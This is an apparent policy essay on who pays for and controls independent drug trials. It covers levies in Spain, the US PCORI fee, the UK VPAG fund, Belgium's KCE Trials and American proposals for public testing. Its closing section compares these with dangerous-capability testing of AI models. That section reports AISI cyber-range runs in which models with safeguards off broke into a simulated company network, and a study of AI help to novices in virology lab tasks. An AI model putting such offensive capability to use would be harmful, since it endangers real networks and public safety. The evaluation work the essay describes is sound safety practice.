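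Spain's parliament had meanwhile moved the charge into a general law on medicines, *Ley 29/2006, de 26 de julio* (BOE, 2006). Part of the money was for public biomedical research, including funding calls for independent clinical research. As in Italy, companies paid and public bodies picked the studies. The charge is now in a consolidated text, *Real Decreto Legislativo 1/2015, de 24 de julio* (BOE, 2015), which replaced almost all of the 2006 law. It is unclear how much of the money still reaches independent trials.

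Because the health service buys the drugs, it can check a company's sales figures against its own purchases. But the charge has covered only products that pharmacies dispense, according to the trade magazine Pharmatech, and hospitals dispense many of the newest and most expensive drugs.

A draft Spanish medicines law would extend the charge to hospital products. Farmaindustria, the industry association, objected in *Medidas para acelerar la inversión biofarmacéutica en España* (2025) that this would make Spain less attractive to investors. If the charge were extended, the association wanted a lower rate and larger discounts so that total receipts would not rise. The government had approved a medicines bill by August 2026, according to the bulletin Salud y Fármacos.

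The discounts come from a programme called Profarma, in which the industry ministry grades companies on their manufacturing, economic performance and research. A company's grade reduces its payment by 5 to 25%, and joint research earns a further 10%, according to the Ministerio de Industria y Turismo's *Industria presenta el Plan Profarma 2025-2026*. A company that owes €10 million can therefore save between €500,000 and €2.5 million from its grade alone. The programme was still running in June 2026, when the ministry graded AstraZeneca and Sanofi "good" and Roche "acceptable".

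Profarma partly reverses the purpose of a research levy, because companies that earn a discount by doing research control that research, and the state collects less money. Spain may gain factories and laboratories in return, which is a reasonable aim for an industry ministry. But the discount gives companies no extra reason to test an old drug against a new one.

It is also debatable whether the industry is paying for research at all. In *Resolución de 17 de marzo de 2016* (2016), Spain's central tax tribunal (Tribunal Económico-Administrativo Central) compared the payments to the volume rebates that businesses commonly get from their suppliers. On that view, the health service is recovering some of what it paid for medicines. A company that expects to pay the rebate can also ask for a higher initial price.

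### An American fee on health insurance

The United States charges the organisations that pay for treatment. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a fee to help fund the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which pays for studies that compare treatments. Health insurers owe the fee on the policies they sell (EY, 2025). Self-insured employers, which cover their employees' medical bills themselves, also owe it.

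The calculation is simple:

annual fee = average number of people covered × amount per person

The PCORI fee is $3.84 per covered person for plan years ending between 1 October 2025 and 30 September 2026, up from $3.47 the year before, according to IFEBP's *IRS Adjusts PCORI Fee* (2025). A self-insured employer whose plan covers 1,000 people pays $3,840. The fee raises $384 million for every 100 million people covered.

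The US tax authorities raise the fee each year in line with national health spending, so it keeps up with the cost of the treatments it helps to compare. Italy's levy is not linked to health spending. The American fee is charged on the number of people insurers and employers cover. They need to know that number, so it is also harder to manipulate than a company's own account of its marketing.

Italy charges companies that try to influence prescribing, while the United States charges organisations that stand to gain from better evidence. An insurer that learns that a cheap drug works as well as an expensive one can save far more than the $3.84 per person it is charged. If it could choose the studies, it might favour those likely to justify paying for less. Pooling the money protects against this, just as it protects Italian trials from drug companies.

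Insurers and employers probably pass most of the cost on through higher premiums or lower wages. The fee then works like a small tax on having health insurance that charges a cleaner as much as a surgeon. People without insurance pay nothing, although they too benefit from the research. The unfairness is slight when the fee is under $4 a year, but a much larger fee would be hard to defend.

Congress originally set the fee to expire in 2019 and then extended it, according to NIS Benefits' *2026 PCORI Fee Announced*. It now applies to plan years that end before 1 October 2029, as Adams explains in *2026 PCORI Fee Announced*. For calendar-year plans, the last year subject to the fee is 2028.

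An expiry date forces politicians to decide whether the research is worth its cost, but it complicates funding for long trials. The Italian trial of mitotane in adrenal cancer, for example, needed at least six years for enrolment and follow-up. A trial of that length starting now would outlast the fee by about three years, so the institute would have to set money aside for it or count on another extension.

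### Britain's company money for company trials

Drug companies in Britain return part of their sales revenue to the government under an agreement that keeps the National Health Service's medicines bill affordable. The current agreement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *2024 Voluntary Scheme for Branded Medicines Pricing, Access and Growth*, runs from 2024 to 2028. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry negotiated it on the companies' behalf. Companies that stay out are covered by a statutory scheme instead.

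Under the agreement, companies also pay an extra percentage of their eligible sales to fund an investment programme. The government expected these payments to raise about £400 million.

| Year | Extra payment, share of sales |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.03% |
| 2025 | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 1.0% |
| 2027 | 0.9% |
| 2028 | 0.3% |

The combined rate for 2026 is 15.5%, according to ABPI's *Building momentum through the VPAG review*, so the investment programme gets only about £1 of every £15 that companies pay.

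Once companies have paid, the money counts as public funding and DHSC is responsible for all decisions on allocating it. Neither the ABPI nor its members have any role in those decisions. These rules seem to separate payment from the choice of projects about as strictly as Italian law does.

But the companies had already agreed with the government what the money was for. About 75% is for clinical trials, with the stated aim of speeding up "commercial trials in the UK". Another 20% is for manufacturing, and 5% is for the bodies that assess whether the health service should pay for a drug. The ABPI also helps write the work programmes and sits on the group that oversees progress. A company that uses the new facilities can still choose its trial's question and comparator and control the data. Pooling industry money under public management therefore doesn't necessarily make the trials independent.

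Barham reports in *Industry exercises option for midpoint review of VPAG Investment Fund* that the programme has set up 15 centres for commercial research in England, three more than planned, four in Scotland, and one each in Wales and Northern Ireland. By March 2026, 28 studies had involved centres in more than one of the four UK nations. That month the programme provided £47.8 million of equipment to 51 hospital and other health service trusts and 79 primary care organisations in England, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Almost £50m from pharmacy manufacturers' levy to be used for expansion*.

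It is too early to tell whether this has brought more patients into trials. Recruitment to industry trials in the UK fell by 25% between 2022/23 and 2024/25, according to ABPI figures in Clinical Trials Arena's *NHS awarded £47.8m to upgrade equipment to improve clinical trials*. The centres opened only in April 2025, so the programme can hardly have caused the fall. More recently, the time needed to set up a trial fell from 169 days to 122 within a year, according to pharmaphorum's *Health, growth & renewal*. The programme may explain some of that improvement, but the government was pressing hospitals to start trials faster anyway.

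Independent researchers may benefit too, because hospitals can use the same freezers, scanners and trained nurses for their studies. But they may lose out if commercial trials, which often earn hospitals a profit, take up experienced staff's time. The agreement does not reserve any of the new capacity for non-commercial work.

The ABPI, which represents the companies, could also end the programme with 12 months' notice if a review in June 2026 found clear evidence that it was not delivering. That would have stopped the last 18 months of payments, which at constant sales make up about a quarter of the total, or roughly £100 million. Barham, writing during the review, thought early closure unlikely because most projects were on track. Still, managers have good reason to keep the industry satisfied if they know it can withdraw a quarter of their budget. Italian companies have no comparable power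 because their payments are compulsory.

Outsiders may struggle to trace how the money is spent, because the government mixes it with its existing budgets and has said it will not account specifically for the programme's share. Barham notes that the review's progress tracker left out the actual sums allocated to clinical trials. AIFA's accounts are hard to read, but they do at least show how much the levy raised and how much of it went to research.

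### Independent trials from the public budget

Britain pays for independent trials mainly through the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), which gets its budget from the health department. It can identify a question that matters to patients or the health service, advertise it, and pay a university or hospital team to answer it. Researchers can propose their own questions too. The NIHR also runs the English centres for commercial research, so one organisation serves both the public's need for independent evidence and companies' need for faster trials.

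Belgium started much later, in the autumn of 2015, when its health minister asked the Belgian Health Care Knowledge Centre (KCE) to fund and coordinate large non-commercial trials of existing treatments, according to an interview in PharmaBoardroom (2020). KCE is a semi-governmental institution that advises on health policy. Its programme, KCE Trials, began in 2016 and has about €9 million a year (Hulstaert, 2024, *Belgium-Netherlands Funding of International Trials*). It has funded more than 50 trials, according to the professional association Healixia.

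KCE looks for questions that companies have little reason to study. Its trials may compare drugs with each other or with surgery, psychotherapy or a change of diet. In *«KCE Trials»* (2018), Hulstaert, Verleye and colleagues, who helped to set up the programme, also point to a lack of research on children and older people. AIFA's 2025 call on resistance and precision medicine was open only to drug trials, so it could not have paid for a comparison of two operations. A levy on drug companies doesn't require limiting the money to drug trials, but it makes that limit easier to defend.

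KCE also tries to prevent the failures that cost Italy money, especially poor recruitment, which was the costliest. Both KCE and the institution that will run a trial check whether it is feasible, sometimes with the help of a contract research company. KCE bases the budget on the trial's activities, pays part of it in advance and releases the rest as the team reaches agreed milestones. It then tracks recruitment through an online dashboard.

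A small country may not have enough patients for a large trial, so in 2017 KCE agreed to hold joint calls with ZonMw, a Dutch public research funder. KCE provides €3 million of the €9 million for each call. A panel of twenty experts and four patients, half from each country, scores the proposals for relevance and scientific quality. Its chair comes from the NIHR. By contrast, AIFA's 2025 commission had no seats for patients.

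| Joint call | Proposals | Outcome by May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 38 | 5 funded, 2 of them successes with results due soon |
| 2021 | 41 | 4 funded, all still running |
| 2023 | 26 | 9 shortlisted, decision due soon |

If the first two calls spent their full budgets, the average grant was about €2 million, twice AIFA's current maximum. Larger grants allow larger trials, which are more likely to settle a question. But the table also shows that publicly funded, carefully selected trials can still be slow. Six years after the first call, Hulstaert counted two of the five trials as successes, and neither had reported results yet.

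KCE advises on health policy but does not decide it, whereas AIFA negotiates drug prices and so has a stake in the results of its trials. This gives KCE an advantage that is unrelated to where the money comes from. But KCE still faces pressure to save money. In its 2025 call, KCE asked for studies with a potential "return on investment", which favours trials of cheaper treatments over trials that might justify spending more.

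### What does a levy add to ordinary taxation?

Belgium's experience suggests that a government can pay for independent trials on this scale without a levy. KCE's €9 million a year is about 75 cents per person in Belgium. The €5 million that AIFA's board assigned to independent research in 2025 is about 8 cents per person in Italy. Including all the rare-disease money, some of which is not for trials, raises that to about 31 cents. Britain's companies are paying about 87 pence per person each year to make commercial trials easier to run.

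One argument for funding this research from general taxation is that better evidence helps every patient and future taxpayer. The total cost is also tiny compared with what a health service spends on treatment. *Publicly funded practice-oriented clinical trials*, a literature review for organisations that pay for health care, argues that such trials may more than repay their cost. If so, a health service should fund them out of self-interest, whether or not anyone can make the industry pay.

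General taxation also avoids bargaining with the companies that pay a levy. Spanish companies won discounts for their own research, and British companies obtained a programme that serves their trials. Ordinary taxpayers have no association to demand a say in how the government spends the money. Italy's levy has largely avoided such bargaining, perhaps because it is too small for companies to contest.

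A levy may not shift the cost of research to the industry. The health service is often a drug company's largest customer, so a company that can raise its prices may recover the payment from the same public budget the levy was meant to spare. Companies can recover a charge on sales more easily than one on promotion, since they can avoid part of a promotion charge by advertising less. Competition and price controls limit how much companies can recover, and the split between shareholders and taxpayers probably varies from drug to drug.

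A levy does not guarantee more research, because a finance minister can respond to the new money by cutting the existing research budget by the same amount. On the GIMBE Foundation's figures for 2015, a cut of about 11% in Italy's funding for research hospitals and competitive health research would have offset AIFA's whole programme.

The case for a levy is mostly political. Trials of old drugs have few powerful supporters, and their benefits arrive long after the next election. A research budget that depends on an annual vote is easy to cut when money is short, while a levy keeps bringing in revenue unless someone changes the law. A minister decided to fund KCE Trials, and a later minister could presumably reverse that decision.

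However, that protection is only as good as the spending rules. AIFA has let large sums build up between its irregular funding calls, whereas KCE's yearly budget gives it a reason to commit money regularly.

Fairness also gives some support to a levy, but less to Spain's charge than to Italy's. Spain's charge is based on sales, so it applies equally to a heavily marketed drug and an old one that nobody advertises.

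Whether to introduce a levy depends largely on what a government would do without one. A levy might mostly replace tax money in a country like Britain, where ministers already fund independent trials reliably, but it could determine whether such trials happen at all in countries without reliable funding. In either case, the government could give the proceeds to a body that, like KCE, has no role in setting drug prices, and require it to hold a funding call every year.

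## Could public bodies run the trials that decide drug approval?

Even a well-run research fund leaves the pivotal trials that decide approval with the manufacturer. If the manufacturer picks a weak comparator or an outcome measure that favours its drug, doctors may have little other evidence for years. A later independent trial can correct misleading results, but by then many patients will have taken the drug.

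Several American critics would take these trials out of companies' hands. The law professor Marc Rodwin, in *Independent Drug Testing to Ensure Drug Safety and Efficacy* (2015), describes six arrangements, starting with the one that gives companies the most control:

1. Companies test their own drugs with little regulation.
2. Companies run the trials, and a regulator sets standards and inspects.
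3. Companies run the trials but must use certified researchers.
4. Companies run the trials but must register them or disclose the results.
5. The government picks independent organisations to run the trials.
6. A government agency runs the trials itself.

The FDA sets standards and inspects, and since 2007 American law has required companies to register many of their trials. Rodwin argues that stricter inspection, certification and disclosure would not remove the bias, because researchers' income would still depend on the company that hired them.

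### The bills that Congress never passed

At Senate hearings between 1959 and 1961, Maxwell Finland of Harvard Medical School suggested that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, should arrange drug tests. He preferred this to testing by the FDA, which would then have to judge its own work. Other doctors suggested that the industry pay into a common fund. Dale Console, a former medical director of the drug company Squibb, wanted a central agency to choose the researchers and keep their names from the companies.

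Senators had plenty of evidence that company testing was unreliable. In 1962 a manufacturer stopped selling the cholesterol drug MER/29 after reports of harm, and investigators later found fraud in the animal studies. The FDA surveyed 155 clinical investigators between 1972 and 1974 and found that 74% had broken at least one legal requirement.

In 1971 Senator Gaylord Nelson introduced a bill to create a national drug testing centre within the FDA. Companies would pay into a common fund, and the health secretary would decide whether the centre or an outside organisation tested each drug. The secretary would also publish the methods and results. Companies could still run their own trials if they disclosed them. Nelson kept reintroducing the proposal until he lost his seat in 1980.

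The FDA, the manufacturers' association and the American Medical Association all opposed it. A government review panel was more sympathetic in 1977, and preferred a system in which the government hired the researchers and billed the drug's sponsor. But the reform that the FDA backed the following year was much milder. It included a national centre that would do some drug research of its own, and it never got out of committee. According to Rodwin, discussion of independent testing then almost stopped until the 1990s.

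No country seems to have adopted such a scheme, and the European Medicines Agency's 2026 guideline still makes the sponsor responsible for the trial. Some other American proposals do not address who should control company trials. Good Science Project's *Creating a Clinical Trial Committee at the NIH* would put one committee in charge of the trials the NIH already funds. The Next System Project goes much further than Nelson, proposing that a public institute develop drugs from start to finish.

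### How the newer schemes would work

Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote the best known of the modern proposals. In an earlier version, *Patents, profits & American medicine* (2002), Angell and Relman would have let companies keep funding trials if academic researchers controlled the design, the analysis and the decision to publish, though they also mentioned a public agency as an alternative. In *The Truth About Drug Companies* (2004), Angell settled on a public body, an Institute for Prescription Drug Trials within the NIH.

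Every drug company would pay the institute a percentage of its revenue, whether or not it had a drug to test. The institute would contract with researchers at academic medical centres, who would design the trial, analyse the data, write the papers and decide about publication. The NIH and the researchers would jointly own the data. Trials would have to compare new drugs with existing treatments. Angell expected the institute to run every proposed trial that had scientific merit, and wanted a way to appeal against refusals. The academic centres could not own shares in the industry, and the researchers could have no financial ties to the companies whose drugs they tested. Angell repeated the proposal in a medical journal in 2008, according to BioCentury's *Call for NIH to control all clinical research* (2008).

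Sheldon Krimsky proposed a similar go-between in *Publication Bias, Data Ownership, and the Funding Effect in Science* (2006). As Rodwin summarises it, an independent institute would contract with independent researchers, and the sponsoring company would control neither.

Lewis, Reichman and So (2007), an economist, a lawyer and a global health specialist at Duke University, argue that trial results are a public good. One doctor's use of a result leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so a market will produce too few results. They propose that the government award testing contracts by competition to organisations with no ties to drug companies. Scientific panels would check each design for bias and, with advice from the regulator, insist on a suitable comparator. The plan covers every phase of testing for drugs, vaccines, medical devices and diagnostic tests.

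The economist Dean Baker (2008) builds on that plan but relies more on competition. A federal agency would sign 8- to 12-year contracts with several testing companies whose areas of work overlapped. These companies, rather than the government or the manufacturer, would choose which drugs to test, based on laboratory and animal studies. One company could run a drug's early trials and another its later ones, because all the data would be online. Any contact between a tester and a manufacturer would be on the record.

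Rodwin would begin with the trials that support an application for approval, because a company that wants to sell a drug cannot avoid them. An agency such as the NIH would select the testing organisation, and the FDA would judge the results as it does now. Outside experts would review the trial's protocol, the public could comment on it, and the agency could demand changes before the trial started. Rodwin thinks the FDA could probably introduce this by regulation, without a new law. That may be optimistic, because companies would probably contest it strongly.

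| Scheme | Who pays | Who picks the testers | Who designs the trial | Who gets the data | What the company may still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson's bills | All companies, through a common fund | The health secretary | A public centre or outside organisation | The public gets methods and results | Run and disclose its own trials |
| Angell | All companies, by revenue | An institute at the NIH | Academic researchers | The NIH and the researchers own it | Appeal if the institute refuses a trial |
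| Lewis and colleagues | Government and the drug's maker | Government, by competition | Testers, checked by scientific panels | The public gets full results | Choose which drugs to put forward |
| Baker | Government | A federal agency | Testing companies | The public gets everything | Run its own trials |
| Rodwin | Usually the drug's maker | The NIH or another agency | Testers, after expert review | The public gets at least the protocol | Comment on the protocol |

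The schemes differ most in how they prevent too many weak drugs from entering trials. Today a company thinks hard before it starts a large trial, because it is spending its own money. Under Angell's plan one more trial would cost the company nothing extra, so the institute's experts alone would have to turn weak drugs away. Baker's testing companies would choose which drugs to test, but they would neither profit from a good drug nor lose much by overlooking one. Under the plan from Lewis and colleagues, companies would keep paying a significant part of the cost, and the government would cover a larger share for the drugs with the greatest potential benefit.

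Charging the manufacturer for the whole trial, as the 1977 panel suggested, would be simpler still. The company would have to risk its own money on the drug but have no say over who tested it or how. But small companies would still need to find investors for an expensive trial.

### How big would the bill be?

A rough estimate of the cost of pivotal trials needs three numbers:

annual cost = new drugs approved × pivotal trials per drug × average cost of a trial

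Angell and Relman count 53 innovative drugs that reached the American market in 1996 and 27 in 2000. The table is based on Oostrom's average cost of $35 million and an assumed two pivotal trials per drug. Because the estimate is so rough, it uses an exchange rate of one dollar to one euro.

| What the public body pays for | Cost per year | Number of €20 million Italian calls |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials for each of 27 drugs | $1.9 billion | about 95 |
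| Two trials for each of 53 drugs | $3.7 billion | about 185 |
| One trial for each of 53 drugs | $1.9 billion | about 93 |
| All clinical testing by industry (Baker, for 2007) | $20 billion | about 1,000 |

The first three figures are too low because they leave out drugs that fail. If half the drugs that reached this stage failed, and each needed as many trials as a successful one, the cost would double.

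Pivotal trials are expensive relative to the budget of Italy's programme. Two trials of a single drug, at $70 million in total, would cost about as much as three and a half of AIFA's €20 million funding calls. The whole Italian levy raised €47.5 million in 2025, which would pay for one average trial with a little left over.

Baker's figure is higher mainly because it also covers early trials, failed drugs and studies of drugs already on sale. Baker started from two estimates of the industry's research spending in 2007, $22 billion and $52 billion, and assumed that about half went on clinical testing. That gave a range of roughly $12 billion to $26 billion. At about $14,000 per participant, $20 billion would pay for some 1.4 million trial participants a year. Baker expected the cost to grow by about 10% a year for a decade, reaching about $52 billion by 2017.

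Most of this would not be new spending, because patients and insurers already pay for the trials through drug prices. Lewis and colleagues expect the total to fall, since a public programme could avoid duplicate tests and share results that show early on which drugs won't work. But they also expect better information to increase demand for trials, which would raise the total. Franz Ingelfinger, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, testified to the Senate in the late 1960s. He accepted that independent testing would reduce bias but thought it might not be worth the cost.

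Moving the expense into a public budget is harder. Baker proposes letting Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, negotiate drug prices and spend the savings on trials. Baker estimated that negotiation would cut what Medicare paid by 40 to 60%. At those rates, Medicare would have to be spending $33 billion to $50 billion a year on drugs before negotiation to free up $20 billion. Since 2022 American law has allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs, but Congress did not reserve the savings for trials.

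A single country would also be paying for evidence that every other country could use. Companies can submit the same pivotal trials to regulators around the world and recover the cost from patients in all those markets. A government that ran the trials could recover its costs abroad only by charging the companies. That may be one reason no government has wanted to go first.

### Would new drugs arrive later?

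The manufacturers' association warned in 1974 that a public testing centre would drastically slow down drug research. Rodwin puts the time a new drug takes to reach the market at about 15 years, including six and a half to eight and a half years of human trials. Rodwin replies that researchers chosen by the NIH have no reason to work more slowly than researchers chosen by a company. Selecting them and designing better trials might take a little longer, but Rodwin considers the extra time worthwhile.

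Italy's experience suggests that the selection could take much longer. The recent wait for a ranking from AIFA was 11 months, and its early studies took 17 months to start. Together, these delays come to well over two years, compared with three to five years for the last phase of testing itself.

Part of this delay arises because AIFA relies on occasional competitions among hospital doctors. Testing organisations with long contracts, as in Baker's plan, could start as soon as a drug was ready. Angell's plan looks slower because it relies entirely on academic centres. Angell and Relman report that companies had moved much of their work away from such centres to get faster service. The centres' share of industry-sponsored trials fell from 80% to less than 40% in about ten years. Angell and Relman accept that academics could not handle the current number of trials, and propose reducing it by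 refusing trials with little medical value.

Companies also run trials quickly partly by paying doctors between $500 and $15,000 for each patient they enroll. In one study, a doctor stood to earn a $30,000 bonus for enrolling a sixth patient. Angell and Relman argue that such payments tempt doctors to enroll people who don't qualify, including some who may not have the disease. A public tester that paid no bonuses would probably recruit more slowly but get more reliable data.

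Rodwin would compensate companies for any delay by extending the period in which nobody else can sell the drug. American law already grants extensions of up to five years to make up for part of the time a company loses to trials and FDA review. But an extension helps only the company, because patients would still wait longer for the drug and health services would pay the higher price for longer.

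### Would testers know enough about the drug?

A company that has worked on a drug for years knows things an outside team does not, such as which doses caused trouble in animals or which patients responded in early trials. It also has experience running trials, which showed in the data management that Heres and colleagues praised.

The company can write down most of this knowledge and give it to the testers. It could also comment on the proposed dose and entry rules, as long as the testers were free to disagree. Baker's requirement that all contact be on the record would let outsiders see later what the company had advised and whether the testers had followed it.

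However, a tester that rejects good advice can ruin an effective drug's prospects. If the trial uses too low a dose, the drug fails, and the company bears most of the loss for a decision it did not make. Under Baker's plan and Nelson's bills, the company could run its own trial. This is a sensible protection against mistakes, but it would also let a company that disliked a public result pay for a trial designed to contradict it. The regulator would need a rule for such cases, such as treating the company's trial as grounds for repeating the public one but not as a substitute for it.

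### Would companies still invest?

If public bodies took over the cost of trials, drug development should become more attractive to companies, other things being equal. Lewis and colleagues argue that companies could then accept lower prices without cutting their research, because they would have less spending to recover. Under Baker's plan, companies lose revenue from Medicare but no longer pay for trials, and the two balance out for the industry as a whole.

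It would not balance for each company, though. One that sold a lot to Medicare and had few drugs in development would lose, while a start-up with a promising drug and no sales would gain. Angell's charge on revenue would have a similar effect, since established companies would pay for trials of drugs that might compete with their own. This could well help innovation, but the companies with the most money to spend on lobbying would be sure to oppose it.

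Angell's requirement that new drugs be tested against older treatments would probably discourage more investment than public testing itself. By Angell's count, the FDA judged only 22% of the new drugs it approved from 1998 to 2004 to be improvements on what was already available. Angell expects that few "me-too" drugs, which are minor variations on existing ones, would be approved if trials had to show they were better. Companies would then have to concentrate on drugs that do something new.

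Some similar drugs are worth having, however. Competition between them can lower prices, and Baker accepts that a second drug is useful when the first has harmful side effects or interacts badly with other medicines. Baker also notes that two companies may be racing to develop the same kind of drug without knowing which will succeed. A fair rule would therefore require a comparison with the older drug, but wouldn't always require the new one to be better. Governments could adopt this rule whoever runs the trials, so the objection isn't an argument against public testing itself.

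Sponsors would also lose income by giving up control. If Oostrom is right that drugs look better when their makers are involved, companies earn money from effects that are partly illusory. Independent trials would reduce that income and the incentive to develop such drugs, as they are partly intended to do.

### Could the public body stay independent?

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, told senators that the agency should not have to judge research done under its own authority. He also worried that any single institution controlling drug testing would stagnate, as monopolies tend to. Both problems have fairly easy solutions. One agency can commission the trials and another can judge them, as most later proposals provide, and Baker's overlapping contracts would stop any one tester from becoming a monopoly.

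A government that pays for medicines saves money when an expensive drug fails its trial, so Rodwin is too generous in claiming that government agencies have no bias for or against any particular product. Baker lists the agency that runs Medicare among several that could award the contracts, but this conflict of interest would make it a bad choice. AIFA has the same conflict.

Even the NIH can have a financial interest in a drug. Angell and Relman explain that it can license drugs from its own laboratories to companies, and that universities earn royalties on drugs their researchers discovered with public money. An institute within the NIH might therefore have to test a drug from which the NIH or one of its contractors expected income. Angell's ban on owning shares in the industry would not cover royalties. It would be safer to give the trials to a separate agency with no laboratories and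 no drug budget.

Outside pressure would be harder to deal with. Angell reports that the drug industry employed 675 lobbyists in Washington in 2002, at a cost of more than $91 million. The industry would lobby heavily against an institute that could delay or end the development of a valuable drug, and patients' groups would press for trials of treatments for their own diseases. Under the present system, a cut in the FDA's budget slows its reviews but doesn't stop companies from running trials. If a public body ran all the pivotal trials, a budget dispute could hold up every new drug. Charging companies a levy or a fee for each trial would reduce this risk.

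The organisations that carry out the trials need protection too. A testing company that earned most of its money from manufacturers might hesitate to publish a result that one of them disliked. Rodwin thinks the most effective remedy would be to ban testers from all work for manufacturers, but fears that too few organisations would accept this. The fallback is to let testers earn no more than 40% of their research income from manufacturers, and to give preference to those earning 10% or less.

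A limit of 40% still leaves a lot to lose. But if the government took over the pivotal trials, manufacturers would have much less work to offer, so the government could lower the limit as the programme grew.

### Would openness and inspection be enough?

Opponents of public testing have long argued that the government should supervise company trials better instead of replacing them. Some evidence supports them. In 1977 a study found that laboratories were complying poorly with the FDA's new standards for animal testing, but by 1979 compliance had reached 88%. Supervision can evidently reduce careless work quite quickly. Disclosure rules would also directly address unpublished trials, the main source of bias by Oostrom's rough estimate.

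Those rules only help if companies obey them, and at first many did not. Rodwin cites research from 2011, four years after the American registration law, that found 39% of trials had registered late. Only 12% of completed studies had reported their results within a year. Better enforcement would still be far easier than creating a new institute to run the trials.

Krimsky, in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010), doubts that disclosure changes enough. Surveys found that the share of scientific and medical journals asking authors to disclose financial interests rose from 16% to about 85% between 1997 and 2009. Krimsky argues that this replaces "secrecy of bias" with "openness of bias", because readers learn who paid but the study stays the same. Patients also seem to make little use of the information. In a study of 470 people with heart disease, only 5% of those told that an investigator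 owned shares in the company said they would refuse to join the trial for that reason. Krimsky compares disclosure to a judge announcing a financial interest in the private prison to which he is about to send a defendant, since the announcement would not make the sentence acceptable.

The comparison is a stronger argument against relying on disclosure of financial ties than against relying on disclosure of data. If a company has to publish its full study report and each patient's anonymised records, other researchers can redo the analysis and may find any errors. A better comparison would be a judge whose every decision goes to an appeal court with all the evidence.

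However, if a company tested its drug only against a placebo, no new analysis of the data will reliably show whether the drug is better than the standard treatment. The regulator could solve this problem without taking over the trial, by requiring a suitable comparator at a suitable dose. Angell and Relman recommended this in 2002 for both company and public trials.

Full disclosure and a rule on comparators would therefore remove much of the bias at modest cost. They would not remove bias from the many small decisions made during a trial, such as which patients to admit, how to rate their symptoms and when to stop. Public trials would be most useful where those decisions most affect the results, as in psychiatry, and least useful where the outcome is death or a laboratory measurement.

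Nobody knows how much bias would remain, but a pilot programme could measure it. Lewis and colleagues suggest starting with a few pilot projects and evaluating them after a set period. They would choose the drugs with the greatest expected benefit. That makes sense for patients, but it would bias the comparison with company trials, because those drugs should do better whoever ran the trials. If the programme instead chose at random from suitable drugs, the difference between public and company trials would show how sponsors' control affects the results.

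### One independent trial per drug

Silvio Garattini, then director of the Mario Negri Institute, a non-profit drug research centre in Milan, made a more limited demand in 2016. Tognaccini reports that Garattini wanted European law to require at least one independent trial before a new drug could be approved. The company could run the other trials itself. Regulators would have to consider whether the drug added anything to existing treatments, as well as its quality, safety and efficacy.

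Garattini did not say who should pay or choose the researchers, but his proposal could use Rodwin's procedure, in which a public agency picks the testers and the manufacturer pays. The total cost would hardly change if the independent trial replaced one of the two that a company would otherwise run. Garattini's own institute would be an obvious candidate for the work. Rodwin cites it as proof that independent organisations can do such trials well, since it had been running them for nearly 50 years and had about 80 under way each year.

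This arrangement keeps the company's expertise while giving the regulator an independent result to check the company's against. If the company's trial showed a large benefit and the independent one a small benefit, the regulator would know to look for the reason before approving the drug. The arrangement would be harder to apply to rare diseases, where there may be enough patients for only one trial. The regulator would then have to let the independent team run that trial or grant an exemption.

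Harry Dowling, an authority on drug safety, proposed an even narrower scheme to Senator Humphrey's committee in the 1960s, in which the FDA would get money to commission an independent trial only when the company's evidence did not satisfy it. This could have helped with the sepsis drug Xigris, which the FDA approved in 2001. In the main trial, 25% of patients on the drug died, compared with 31% on standard treatment. The FDA's advisers split evenly over whether to recommend approval, and some wanted another trial first, according to Angell. The manufacturer, Eli Lilly, withdrew Xigris in 2011, after a later trial found no reduction in deaths. Lilly had priced the drug at $6,800 per treatment, so an independent trial in 2001, at the average cost of $35 million, would have cost as much as about 5,100 treatments.

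## Who pays for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, and who controls them?

AI developers, like drug companies, test the safety of their own products. A dangerous capability test checks whether a model can do, or help people do, seriously harmful things such as cyberattacks or work on weapons. Some developers also let outside organisations, called evaluators, test their models, but the developers largely decide what the evaluators may see.

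A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, but an AI developer usually hopes that a dangerous capability test finds nothing, because a model that can do serious harm may need expensive safeguards or a later release. A tester who doesn't try hard enough will miss things the model can do, which tends to favour the developer.

### Breaking into a simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on "cyber ranges", or simulated computer networks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new range, Zero Energy. It imitates a company network whose designers had considered likely attacks and reviewed the security. Nobody planted a way in, so the model has to find one by itself.

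Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and gives its time as five hours. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging* (2026).

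AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the test measured what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards and failed, so the lack of safeguards alone doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded.

Tests like this soon become too easy. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older AISI range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The range was a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Within months AISI had a much harder range, and two models had completed that too. An evaluator therefore needs money every year to build new tests.

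### Helping novices in a laboratory

Other tests measure how much a model helps people. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the staff gave no technical guidance.

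The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.76). The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was significant either.

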